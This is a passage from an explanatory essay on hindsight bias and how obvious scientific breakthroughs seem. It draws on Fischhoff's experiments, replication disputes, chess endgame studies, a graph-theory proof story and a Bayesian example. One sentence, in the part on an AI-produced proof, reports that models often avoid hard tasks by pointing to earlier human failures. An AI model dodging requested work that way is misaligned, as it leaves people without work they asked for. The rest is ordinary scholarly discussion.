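# Hindsight Bias in Judging How Obvious a Scientific or Technological Breakthrough Was

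## What hindsight bias is and how it is measured

Hindsight bias, also called the "knew it all along" effect, is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning it than one would without that knowledge. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1970s with wars, elections, medical diagnoses, football matches and trivia questions. More than 800 scholarly papers had dealt with it by the time Roese and Vohs published their review, *Hindsight Bias* (2012). The bias matters for the history of science and technology because almost everyone who judges the difficulty of a breakthrough already knows the answer.

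Natural selection, which Charles Darwin published in 1859, is a well-known example. The anatomist Thomas Huxley, later the theory's most prominent defender, recalled in an 1887 essay that his first reaction to the central idea was "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!" He also recalled that naturalists already knew about variation, the struggle for existence and adaptation, but that he and his colleagues had never suspected that these facts held the answer to the origin of species. The idea may really have been easy, or it may have looked easy only because Darwin had just explained it, and one man's recollection is not enough to tell which.

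### What "obvious" can mean

A breakthrough was obvious, in the strict sense, if competent people using only what their field knew just beforehand were likely to find it. People looking back can easily replace this judgment with a different one. Someone who calls natural selection obvious may mean that it was inevitable, and would have been discovered sooner or later with or without Darwin. That can be true of a very hard idea, since a discovery may be certain within a century and still out of reach this year. They may instead mean that it was foreseeable, and that someone could have predicted it at the time. Huxley's complaint was more personal, that he himself should have thought of it.

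Roese and Vohs similarly divide hindsight bias into distorted memory of one's earlier judgment, beliefs about how likely the event objectively was, and beliefs about one's own ability to predict it. These components can vary independently. Rothfeld, Bayen and Schaper (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms and Cognitions of Foreseeability and Inevitability of Personal Events*, treat "It was bound to happen" and "I didn't see it coming" as separate judgments that a person can hold at the same time. Hartmut Blank and Steffen Nestler reported that combination in 2006 among people looking back on Leipzig's bid for the Olympic Games.

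Most experiments ask only for a probability, so a participant who answers "60 percent" could be describing either how strongly circumstances favored the outcome or how well an observer could have predicted it.

### Two experimental designs

In the hypothetical design, a researcher describes a situation, lists the possible outcomes, and randomly assigns people to two groups. The foresight group reads the description and gives each outcome a probability. The hindsight group reads the same description but is also told which outcome occurred, and is asked to give the probabilities it would have given without that information. The bias is the average probability the hindsight group gives to the reported outcome, minus the average the foresight group gives to the same outcome. Participants judge each question only once and don't have to remember earlier answers.

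In the memory design, the same people make a prediction, learn the outcome, and then try to recall what they predicted. In *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes*, researchers asked players an hour before a match who would win and how confident they were, then asked them after the match to recall those answers.

For questions with a numerical answer, the size of the shift is easy to calculate. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives the example of a person who guesses that humans use 30 muscles for talking and later learns that the correct figure is 72. Suppose this person then recalls having guessed 44. The recalled guess is 14 higher than the original, which is a third of the 42-muscle gap between the original guess and the truth. Ordinary forgetting would scatter recalled answers on both sides of the original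 guess, so only a consistent shift toward the truth counts as bias.

Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias in both designs within a single experiment. They also reversed the order of the memory design. Participants who had first judged with the outcome in mind gave lower probabilities when then asked for a foresight judgment, so people who know an outcome can partly set it aside.

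Judgments about breakthroughs mostly resemble the hypothetical design. People rarely record how likely they think a discovery is before it happens, so there is usually no earlier judgment to recall. A critic who calls the discovery obvious is therefore guessing how the problem would have looked to someone who did not know the solution.

### Fischhoff's experiments of 1975

The hypothetical design goes back to the doctoral work of the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. His *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) used four events that students were unlikely to know: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases from a therapist's files. Each participant read a passage of about 150 words with four possible outcomes and divided 100 percent among them. One group read the passage alone.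 Four other groups read it with a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four received a false report.

These are the averages for the Gurkha war among English-speaking students, with 20 people in each group. The British in fact won.

| Outcome | Probability from the foresight group | Probability from the group that read this outcome as true | Difference in points |
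|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

The last column shows the hindsight bias. All the groups read the same passage, and the four outcomes are mutually exclusive, yet the probabilities in the third column add up to about 171 percent. A real pattern in the passage could have justified a high probability for one outcome, but not for all four.

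Fischhoff ran the experiment six times across the four events, which gave 24 comparisons of this kind. In every one, people who were told an outcome rated it more probable than the foresight group did, by 3.6 to 23.4 points and by 10.8 on average. Being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, so that a 1 in 3 chance came to look like an even bet. The proportional increase tended to be larger for outcomes that the foresight group had thought less likely. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", but the shift toward seeing an outcome as inevitable usually stopped well short of certainty. Only 2.1 percent of those told an outcome gave it a probability of 100 percent.

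The announcements also changed which facts looked important. Participants rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses got 4.28 from the foresight group, 5.78 from people who believed the British had won, and 4.11 from people who believed the Gurkhas had.

Raising a probability estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare, and may be right to think a Gurkha victory likelier than it had seemed. Fischhoff conceded this, and added that nobody can prove a probability wrong for a war that happened once. His second experiment was a better test because it asked participants to disregard the outcome. Eighty statistics students at the University of the Negev read the passages with an announced outcome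 and had to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Students who knew they had learned from the outcome could have corrected for it. The probabilities they gave the announced outcomes were still 9.2 points above the foresight averages, and 13 of 16 comparisons went in the expected direction. Participants either did not notice the influence or could not undo it.

Fischhoff did not recruit a new foresight group for that experiment. He reused the averages from the first one, so for two of the events he was comparing students from different universities. The Gurkha passage, which has since become the standard illustration of the bias, showed little evidence of it here. Students who were trying to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8 percent, compared with 29.4 percent in foresight, and two of the other three outcomes shifted in the direction opposite to the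 bias. Fischhoff saw no explanation other than sampling error.

In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Relative to the experiment's own comparison group, students who had read an outcome guessed that the others had assigned it a higher probability in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 points on average. This experiment is the closest to judging a breakthrough, because a critic of a past scientist is also estimating what someone else could have seen.

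Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth ran the first study with a memory design at about the same time. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the probability of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their predictions as closer to the actual outcomes than they had been (summarised in Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007, *Hindsight Bias*). Many events that people had called very unlikely did happen, but almost none of these surprises remained in the forecasts they remembered.

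### How large the effect is

Percentage points can measure the bias within a single questionnaire. To combine studies that used percentages, rating scales and numerical guesses, researchers convert each result into an effect size, d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Suppose a foresight group gives an outcome 30 percent on average, a hindsight group gives it 40 percent, and the standard deviation is 25 points. Then d = (40 − 30) / 25 = 0.4. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 66 percent of the hindsight group will be above the foresight group's average, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. In Fischhoff's first experiment the share was slightly over 70 percent, which implies a d slightly above 0.5 under the same assumption.

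Two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) found a lower average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. They called the effect small and thought it less worrying than researchers had assumed. They estimated that at most 7 to 27 percent of people, and possibly no one, might make a different decision because of it, depending on the task and the kind of outcome. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, coded 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. No later overall meta-analysis appears to have replaced that figure.

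Both teams found unusually large effects for almanac questions, which have short factual answers. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real-world events and case histories, which are closer to the story of a discovery. Eighty-three of their 95 studies had been published, and since journals tend to prefer positive results, the true average may be somewhat lower. But a 2026 study of 399 people, *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, found an effect of similar size (d = 0.36). Participants remembered their confidence before a task as closer to their actual performance than it had been. That d measures a shift within the same people, so it is only loosely comparable to the pooled figures.

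Popular accounts can make the bias sound larger than these results suggest. *Hindsight bias*, an explainer on the rationality forum LessWrong, says that people who know the answer "vastly overestimate" how obvious it was. An average d of 0.39 is a moderate shift, with a great deal of overlap between the groups. However, this figure may not apply to inventions and theories, because Fischhoff's foresight groups chose among four outcomes already written down for them. Before 1859, Huxley had no such list with natural selection on it, and an experiment that supplies the list cannot measure how much easier the list makes the problem.

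### Whether the 1975 results replicate

An online atlas of replications lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff (1975), one successful and two failed. The successful one is by Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*. Their Study 1 repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which participants were told to ignore the outcome. It included 890 people and found an average d of 0.60. Chen and colleagues describe the study as a very close replication.

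Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) report one of the failed replications in *Hindsight Bias*. They also repeated the second experiment, with 431 people in Brazil and a preregistered plan, and found no significant difference between foresight and hindsight judgments. When they pooled all their comparisons, d was 0.12, still in the expected direction but very small, and they concluded that the original has low replicability. Their printed confidence interval is 0.07 to 0.37. The estimate normally falls near the middle of such an interval, but the middle of this one is 0.22, so one of the three numbers may be a misprint.

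The other failure on the list is a 2024 study by Pinto, which also added depressive symptoms to Fischhoff's design. The atlas quotes its result in a sentence almost identical to one in the abstract by Seda and colleagues, so the two entries may rest on the same data. Until someone checks this, counting the record as two failures against one success gives the failures too much weight.

Sample size explains at most part of the disagreement. If the Brazilian study's 431 participants were divided evenly into five groups, as in Fischhoff's first experiment, each group had about 86 people, and a comparison of two groups would detect a true d of 0.39 about 70% of the time. With the same design, Chen and colleagues would have had 178 people per group and detected that effect about 95% of the time. The smaller study could therefore plausibly have missed an effect of average size, but it would nearly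 always have detected one of 0.60. The two teams tested different populations with what were meant to be close copies of one experiment, so either the vignettes produce much more bias in some people than in others, or at least one of the estimates is far from the true value.

Evidence for the bias extends beyond these vignettes. The pooled averages draw on many other materials, and the memory design has produced the effect repeatedly. But the Brazilian result undermines the idea of a standard correction. If someone judges in hindsight that an invention was 70 percent likely, nobody can subtract a known amount to recover the estimate a foresight group would have given.

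### Fischhoff's view fifty years on

Fischhoff, in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), describes the bias as a failure to realise how much observing an event has changed one's perception of the world. He counts it as a form of overconfidence, because people who underestimate how much an event taught them also underestimate how much they still have to learn. He reports that researchers have found it in many kinds of experimental and real settings, and that other disciplines have implicated it in problems such as patent evaluation and historical analysis.

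Fischhoff writes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Similarly, Guilbault and colleagues found that studies with a procedure meant to reduce the bias produced effects no smaller than other studies did. Blank and colleagues were a little more hopeful about asking people to reason through how things could have gone otherwise, but added that a sizable reduction usually takes great effort. Fischhoff suggests that helping people reconstruct the perspective they had before the event might reduce the bias.

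## Why a solved problem looks easy: the comparison with chess

People who know the solution to a problem have difficulty imagining how the problem looked before, even in chess. The rules of chess are short, every fact is visible, and a solver can go from seeing no solution to finding the answer obvious in a few minutes. A chess problem is therefore a convenient small model of a breakthrough, although it leaves out some of what makes research hard.

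### Réti's study of 1921

In 1921 the chess master Richard Réti published an endgame study, a composed position with a stated goal, with only four pieces. White has a king on h8 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on a6 and a pawn on h5. (Letters stand for columns, from left to right, and numbers for rows, counted from White's side.) White moves first and must draw. Kings move one square in any direction. White's pawn moves up the board and Black's moves down it, one square at a time, and a pawn that reaches the far end becomes a queen, which is normally enough to win.

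White's position looks hopeless. Black's pawn needs four moves to reach h1. White's king would have to capture it there by White's fifth move, but h1 is seven king moves away. Advancing White's own pawn does not help, because after 1.c7 Kb7 Black's king captures it on the next move and White's king is still too far away. Readers can feel the effect of a solution by looking for a better first move before reading on.

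White draws with 1.Kg7, moving the king down the long diagonal toward both pawns. A diagonal step takes the king one move, just as a straight step does. Three steps straight down from h8 lead to h5, and three diagonal steps lead to e5, on the same row but three columns closer to White's own pawn. The king can therefore chase Black's pawn while threatening to help White's pawn become a queen. Black needs two moves to remove that threat, one to approach the white pawn and one to capture it, and this gives White the two moves it was short of.

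The table gives the important lines of play. K marks a king move, x a capture, =Q a promotion to queen, + a check, and three dots a move by Black.

| Black's choice | How the game continues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1...h4 2.Kf6 h3 | 3.Ke7 h2 4.c7 Kb7 5.Kd7 h1=Q 6.c8=Q+ | Each side has a queen: draw |
| 1...h4 2.Kf6 Kb6 3.Ke5 h3 | 4.Kd6 h2 5.c7 h1=Q 6.c8=Q | Each side has a queen: draw |
| 1...h4 2.Kf6 Kb6 3.Ke5 Kxc6 | 4.Kf4 h3 5.Kg3 h2 6.Kxh2 | Only the kings remain: draw |
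| 1...Kb6 2.Kf6 Kxc6 | 3.Kg5 h4 4.Kxh4 | Only the kings remain: draw |
| 1...Kb6 2.Kf6 h4 | 3.Ke5 | Same position as in the two lines with 3.Ke5 above |

The move 3.Ke5 looks odd until its purpose is clear. If White chases Black's pawn with 3.Kg5, Black replies 3...h3 and stays one step ahead. If White goes to help White's own pawn with 3.Ke7, Black captures it and the white king is too far away to catch the h-pawn. The white king has nine four-move routes from h8 to d6, where it protects its pawn. Only one of them passes through e5, from which the king can still turn back and catch Black's pawn.

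The four pieces are on the same squares as before, but it is now hard to look at the position without noticing the diagonal.

### Finding and checking

In a "mate in two", another common kind of chess problem, White has to make a first move such that, whatever Black replies, White can give checkmate on the next move. Suppose each player has 30 legal moves at every turn. An exhaustive search for the solution would cover 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 sequences of moves. Someone who has the solution, meaning the first move and the right answer to each reply, needs to check only 30 sequences, one for each Black reply, which is 900 times fewer.

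The gap widens as problems get longer. A mate in three has five turns, compared with three for a mate in two, so there are 30⁵, or 24.3 million, sequences but only 30 × 30 = 900 lines to check. The ratio is 27,000, and each extra move multiplies it by 30.

A solver doesn't need to work through every sequence, because one good reply by Black is enough to rule out a wrong first move. A solver who always guessed that reply at once would need to check only 30 final moves to reject each wrong first move. Rejecting all 29 takes 870 lines, and confirming the right one takes at least 30 more. Even with this impossible luck, the solver does 30 times the work of someone who reads the answer and only has to confirm it.

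Human solvers rely on patterns to narrow the search, and the patterns can mislead them. *Chess* (Hartston, 1997), a newspaper column, discusses a mate in two that a composer named Dombrovsky published in 1977. A white rook on e7 blocks White's idle queen, so moving the rook aside seems natural. Moving it to a7, c7 or d7 threatens mate, but Black can answer each move with the pawn move 1...e5. The rook also seems to be needed on e7 to guard a square beside Black's king. The solution is 1.Rxe6, which gives up that guard and lets the king onto the square. If the king takes the rook, the queen mates on f7. If Black's rook takes it, the queen mates on b7, and if Black defends with the knight, White's rook mates on d6.

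Once the first move is known, those few variations are nearly all that remains of the problem. Someone who reads the solution never spends twenty minutes on the rook moves to a7, c7 and d7, so has no reason to count them as part of the difficulty. Hartston connects such oversights with research by the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, who found that an idea already fixed in a player's mind can block similar but better ideas. A solver who starts with the wrong rook move may therefore have more trouble finding the solution than one who has not yet started.

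The solution also changes which features of the position look important. A player first sees the guard on e6 as a fixed requirement, then as the obstacle once the solution is known, much as the facts about the Gurkha war changed in importance for Fischhoff's participants. A history of a discovery has the same effect because it usually lists only the facts that turned out to matter. Scientists at the time had to pick out those facts from many others that looked just as promising.

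Checking a solution is not always easier than finding it, though. *Notes on Puzzles*, an essay on chess and mathematics puzzles, draws on a book by Michael Adams and Philip Hurtado, who recorded players of different strengths thinking aloud over about 100 chess positions. According to the essay, grandmasters spent about four minutes trying to refute a move for each minute they spent finding it, while amateurs spent about half a minute. In one position, the tempting move is a second attack on a weak pawn, but it fails because Black can sacrifice a bishop and then force a draw by giving check forever. A strong amateur in the book got this position wrong.

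This is consistent with the arithmetic above because the two kinds of checking differ. A grandmaster at the board is testing a move that may be wrong and has to find the opponent's best reply alone, while the reader of a published solution is confirming a move that someone has already tested, with the best replies supplied. Most readers check only the main line and trust the rest of the 30, so the solution spares them most of the testing as well as finding the move.

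### Knowing that an answer exists

A chess problem carries information before anyone solves it, because the words "White to move and draw" guarantee that a draw exists. The same is true of exercises in a mathematics book. *Notes on Puzzles* describes a struggle with an exercise about a sequence of digits, which is extended by multiplying neighboring digits and writing down the products. The task is to prove that the digit 6 keeps appearing forever. Two 8s in a row give 64, then 24, then a single 8, and the pattern ends. Three 8s in a row give 6, 4, 6, 4, then 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, and then a run of 8s again, so the cycle never ends and contains a 6 each time.

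The proof takes two lines, but the essay's writer would probably have given up on the problem outside a puzzle book. The exercise was in a chapter on checking concrete cases, so the writer printed the first 300 digits and found the pattern. Someone who met the same question in research would have had no guarantee that a solution existed and no hint about how to find it.

The most often told case of this kind comes from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines. Mathematicians ask how many colors a graph needs so that no two joined dots share a color. A clique, a group of dots that are all joined to one another, needs a different color for each dot, so the number of colors is at least the size of the largest clique. In a perfect graph the two numbers are equal, and they stay equal whichever dots one deletes. Mackenzie (2002), in *Graph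 Theory Uncovers the Roots of Perfection*, gives the example of a mobile phone network in which the dots are transmitters, the lines join those whose ranges overlap, and the colors are channels. If the network's graph is perfect, the company needs only as many channels as there are transmitters in the largest clique. A ring of five dots is not perfect, because it needs three colors but its largest clique has only two dots.

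In 1960 the French mathematician Claude Berge conjectured that if a graph is perfect, its complement is perfect too. The complement has the same dots, joined exactly where the original dots were not. The American mathematician Ray Fulkerson, who built a geometric theory around the question, launched what Grötschel, in *Characterizations of Perfect Graphs*, calls a massive attack on it. Fulkerson showed that the conjecture would follow from a much simpler statement, now known as the replication lemma. According to this lemma, a perfect graph stays perfect if you add a twin of any dot v, joined to v and to everything v is joined to. Fulkerson did not prove the lemma, but the young Hungarian mathematician László Lovász did, and published the result in 1972.

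To prove that last step, we color the original graph with as many colors as its largest clique has dots, which is possible because the graph is perfect. Let S be the set of all dots with the same color as v. We then remove S from the enlarged graph.

- What remains is a part of the original graph, with the twin in place of v, so it is perfect.
- Every largest clique of the enlarged graph has lost a dot. If the clique contains the twin, it also contains v, which is in S. If it does not, it lies in the original graph and uses every color, including the color of S.
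- The remaining graph therefore needs at least one color fewer than the largest clique had dots. Putting S back costs one color, so the colors again match the largest clique.

The same argument works after one deletes any dots, which completes the proof. It takes no advanced mathematics, and readers may wonder how Fulkerson, who had done so much more, could have missed it. Lovász, however, pointed out that Fulkerson had been first to do the more difficult step, as *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports.

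Srinivas Bhogle, who had studied under Berge in France, offers an explanation for Fulkerson's failure to find the proof first in *Claude Berge* (2002), an obituary in Current Science. Fulkerson was very close to a proof, but then decided that the conjecture was false and began to look for counterexamples. When a postcard from Berge told him of Lovász's proof, he completed a proof within hours.

The story is a strong illustration but weaker evidence. Bhogle wrote it some thirty years after the event, and details shift as others repeat it. *Once you know something can be done, doing it is much easier*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog, describes an unnamed mathematician who struggled for many years and then needed only 90 minutes. Neither the years nor the minutes should count for much. It matters more that Fulkerson had already reduced the conjecture to the lemma and that the lemma has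 a one-paragraph proof, both of which the mathematics supports.

If the account is right, the postcard helped Fulkerson because he had been working in the wrong direction. Learning that a statement is true can spare a solver about half the effort if they divide their time evenly between proving it and looking for counterexamples. The news helped Fulkerson much more because he had given up on proving the theorem. It would have helped far less if he had not already spent years on the problem, so a proof within hours is a poor measure of how hard the theorem was for everyone else.

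In a more recent case, people tried to get this advantage without having the knowledge. In July 2026 OpenAI published *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, which settles a conjecture that several mathematicians had proposed independently. The conjecture states that in any graph without a bridge (a line whose removal would split a connected part in two), one can choose cycles, or loops of lines, that together pass along every line exactly twice. The outlines of a cube's six faces do this, since each edge borders two faces. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, the model that produced the proof, took just under an hour with 64 agents working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

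OpenAI also released its instructions to the model, in *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. They included the sentence "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists," although nobody knew at the time that one did. They also told the model not to reply that the problem was open, not to explain why it was difficult, and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the effort. The magazine adds that models often try to avoid such tasks by pointing to earlier human failures. One successful run cannot separate the effect of the assumption from the effect of the 64 agents, but OpenAI evidently thought the assumption worth including.

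An assumption of this kind can also mislead. For decades most mathematicians believed that certain arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best way to place points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reported that one of its models had found an infinite family of better arrangements. A model told to assume that the accepted answer was provable would have been looking for a proof that did not exist. In an older example from chess, Fernando Saavedra, a Spanish priest living in Glasgow and not a strong player, found a win in a four-piece position that people had thought was a draw. His late nineteenth-century solution promotes a pawn to a rook instead of a queen. Anyone who accepted that the position was drawn had no reason to look for that move.

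Readers of a published solution know that the problem can be solved, and which direction to take, before they have followed any of the argument.

### Where the comparison fails

Players in an ordinary game don't have the stated goal that comes with a composed chess problem. In 1914, seven years before Réti's study, Siegbert Tarrasch faced the world champion Emanuel Lasker and exchanged pieces to reach an endgame he thought he was winning. Tarrasch had considered only one route for Lasker's king, through f6. Lasker went through g6, gained a move while Tarrasch's king captured a pawn, and returned along a different diagonal to draw. Réti's study uses the same idea. Nobody had told Tarrasch that the position contained a draw, so he had to decide for himself whether there was anything to look for.

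Researchers are in that situation most of the time, and they often have to find the question as well. Berge noticed that the complements of several known kinds of perfect graph were also perfect, and asked whether this was always so. Lovász's proof depended on someone asking that question. A person who reads the one-paragraph argument today and finds it easy has been given Berge's question and Fulkerson's reduction along with Lovász's step.

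*Notes on Puzzles* gives an example from Isaac Newton's notebooks. Newton asked why breath is more visible in winter than in summer and why water is clearer than vapor, but also whether the soul is immortal and whether Genesis proves that God created time. Modern readers find the mixture strange because they know which of these questions science could answer. Newton did not know this, and may have thought that both kinds could be answered with enough effort.

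The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi based his account of discovery on this difference. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he argued that no fixed set of rules leads across the gap between a problem and the discovery that solves it. He considered recognizing a problem that is both solvable and worth solving to be a discovery in itself. He also argued that someone who has crossed the gap sees the world differently and cannot simply return to the earlier view. The argument is philosophical, but it fits Fischhoff's finding that people who tried to ignore an outcome could not do so completely. It also shows a limit of the chess comparison. A chess player who learns Réti's idea still uses the same rules and pieces, but a physicist or biologist who accepts a new theory may describe the old evidence in terms that did not exist when people were looking for the answer.

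Checking can also take far more work in research than in chess. In 1960 Berge made a second, stronger conjecture that completely described which graphs are perfect. When four mathematicians announced a proof in 2002, Mackenzie expected it to run to 150 or 200 pages and thought other specialists might need a year or more to examine it. Lovász said that the first version of such a proof always has some gaps. In the experimental sciences, checking may need new instruments or years of data. The ratio of 900 to 1 applies to problems like a mate in two, where anyone can confirm the answer at a glance. Breakthroughs that are easy to confirm are also the ones people are most tempted to call obvious, unlike the 2002 proof.

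### What a short solution says about difficulty

A solution is evidence of how hard a problem was, so some change of opinion after seeing it is justified. If a famous problem turns out to have a half-page answer, it may have been easier than people supposed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount of change that the evidence justifies.

Suppose every problem is either easy or hard. A competent team that makes a serious attempt has a 60 percent chance of solving an easy problem and a 10 percent chance of solving a hard one. Before seeing any solution, an observer thinks a certain problem is as likely to be easy as hard. Then a short solution appears. Suppose 80 percent of easy problems and 40 percent of hard ones have short solutions. Out of 100 such problems, 40 of the 50 easy ones and 20 of the 50 hard ones have short solutions. So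 40 of the 60 problems with short solutions are easy, and the probability that this problem is easy rises from 50 to 67 percent.

Now suppose five teams had tried the problem and failed. If the problem was easy, the chance that all five would fail is 0.4⁵, about 1 percent. If it was hard, the chance is 0.9⁵, about 59 percent. Multiplying the earlier odds of 2 to 1 by 0.4⁵ / 0.9⁵ gives odds of about 0.035 to 1, so the probability that the problem was easy falls to about 3 percent.

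| What the observer takes into account | Odds that the problem was easy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A short solution | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| A short solution and one failed team | 0.89 to 1 | 47% |
| A short solution and two failed teams | 0.40 to 1 | 28% |
| A short solution and five failed teams | 0.035 to 1 | 3% |
| The same, and a sixth team's success | 0.21 to 1 | 17% |

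With these numbers, a single serious failure more than cancels the evidence from a short solution. The last row adds the sixth team, which solved the problem and which the earlier rows left out. Success is six times as likely on an easy problem as on a hard one, so counting this team raises the probability that the problem was easy to 17 percent. That is still far below the 67 percent estimated by an observer who has seen the solution and forgotten the failures.

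The numbers are invented, and two of the assumptions behind them are questionable. One is that hard problems have short solutions less often than easy ones, which must be true for a short solution to be evidence that a problem was easy. Every mate in two has a solution two moves long, however hard it is to find, so for those problems the solution's length gives no information about difficulty and the observer should stay at 50 percent.

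The calculation also treats the five teams as independent. If they all learned the same methods and started with the same mistaken idea, as Saariluoma's players might, their failures are closer to one failure repeated five times, and the probability should be nearer 47 percent than 3 percent. OpenAI's instructions for the cycle double cover problem were to keep most of the agents unaware of the currently favored approach so that they would not all converge on it.

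The reactions to that proof show how the two kinds of evidence conflict. Scientific American reported that it needed few new ideas and mostly combined methods people had already tried, and described such conjectures as easy problems disguised as hard ones, whose proofs were always within reach. But the problem went about half a century without a general proof, even though the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon says it received considerable attention. By the reasoning in the table, those years should count heavily against calling the problem easy, at least for the people who were trying to solve it. An hour's work by 64 agents is evidence about what that system could do in 2026, not about how hard the problem was for them.

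Sutherland gives a reason to discount part of the half century. He says experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and the reputation can then sustain itself. If so, nobody was trying to solve the problem during many of those years. The evidence of difficulty is how many people seriously tried, how independent they were, and what they had to work with, but failed attempts rarely leave a complete record. Patent courts face the same incomplete record when they treat the failure of others as a sign that an invention was not obvious.

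## How knowing an answer changes judgment: explanations and puzzle experiments

Psychologists have proposed many reasons why people who know a solution find it hard to imagine not knowing it, and Roese and Vohs sort them into three kinds. Cognitive reasons involve memory and reasoning. Metacognitive reasons involve people's sense of their own thinking, such as the feeling that an answer came easily. Motivational reasons involve what people would like to believe. Each kind leads to different predictions about which breakthroughs will look obvious, and to whom.

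### Absorbing the answer

In 1975, Fischhoff proposed that people immediately and unknowingly absorb a reported outcome into what they know about the event. When later asked what they would have thought beforehand, they have to rebuild that opinion from knowledge that already includes the answer. On this account, warnings and extra effort should do little to reduce the bias, because people cannot reverse a change they never noticed.

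Roese and Vohs describe how the absorption might work. A new fact strengthens the memories that agree with it, while memories that conflict with it stay inactive. They cite a 1999 experiment by Linda Carli in which participants read about a romantic encounter that, for some of them, ended in a rape. A week later, these readers misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending, while the others recalled something closer to an ordinary date.

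The process is less automatic than Fischhoff thought. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which the bias disappeared when researchers discredited the answer after giving it. That should not happen if the answer had merged irreversibly with what people already knew. Steffen Nestler and colleagues had people rehearse a number during the task. The bias appeared with a two-digit number but not with an eight-digit one, which suggests that absorbing an answer takes some mental effort. But participants rehearsed the number both when they learned the answer and when they recalled their own earlier answers, so the load could have disturbed either step.

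The bias can also shrink or grow with time. In a 1988 study of memory for numerical answers, it was smaller when people recalled their guesses a week after learning the correct answers than when they recalled them immediately, perhaps because they had begun to forget the correct answers. Roese and Vohs cite studies of public events, including the verdict in the O. J. Simpson trial, in which the bias grew. Few people forgot that verdict, but they could easily forget how uncertain it had seemed, and the same is probably true of a famous discovery.

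### Mistaking ease for likelihood

The main metacognitive account is based on fluency, the ease people feel when processing something. Someone who follows an explanation easily may take that ease as a sign that the conclusion was always likely. If this is right, anything that makes an answer easier to take in should make it look more foreseeable, even something unrelated to the problem.

Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz asked people to give either two or ten reasons why an event had turned out as it did. People who gave two reasons found the outcome more foreseeable than those who gave ten, even though ten reasons are more evidence, because two reasons come to mind easily and ten do not. The effect vanished when the researchers encouraged people to attribute the ease or difficulty to something arbitrary, such as the lighting in the room. In other work that Bernstein and colleagues review,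 hindsight bias was more frequent when the questions appeared in colors that were easy to read.

Good presentation can also increase hindsight bias. Roese and colleagues showed people a traffic accident either as a computer animation or as text with a diagram, and the animation more than doubled the bias. Textbooks present discoveries with clean diagrams and in a sensible order, which should make the discoveries look easier to make than they were.

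People can also easily mislabel such feelings. *Discovery Misattribution* presents evidence that people who solve a problem can confuse the experience of solving it with remembering the answer.

### Building a causal story

Roese and Vohs also list sensemaking among the cognitive sources of hindsight bias. People who learn an outcome look for its causes and arrange them into a story, and the better the story, the more inevitable the outcome seems. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people can see many possible causes and effects when they think about the future, but fix on a single outcome when they look back, and then underrate chance.

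This account predicts that learning an outcome produces hindsight bias only when people also have material from which to build an explanation. Jennelle Yopchick and Nancy Kim gave participants a description of a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi. Some learned that the Hutu had won and had better-disciplined troops. Others learned that the Hutu had won and had started the battle by marching west. Only the fact about discipline, which could explain a victory, produced hindsight bias.

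Imagining a different outcome can strengthen the bias if it suggests a cause for the actual one. For example, the thought "If she had trained harder, she would have won" also explains why she lost. Similarly, the story that Ray Fulkerson missed his proof because he had started to look for counterexamples makes it seem that he could have found it.

Florian Fessel, Kai Epstude and Roese found that people may also misplace events in time. Their participants repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome during a sequence of events that lasted less than a minute, then learned how it ended and tried to reproduce their estimates. They remembered the pattern well, including how fast their confidence had grown, but placed every rise too early. If the same error occurs over decades, a historian could list the clues to a discovery in the right order and still date the moment when the answer became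 apparent years too early.

### Wanting order and wanting to look competent

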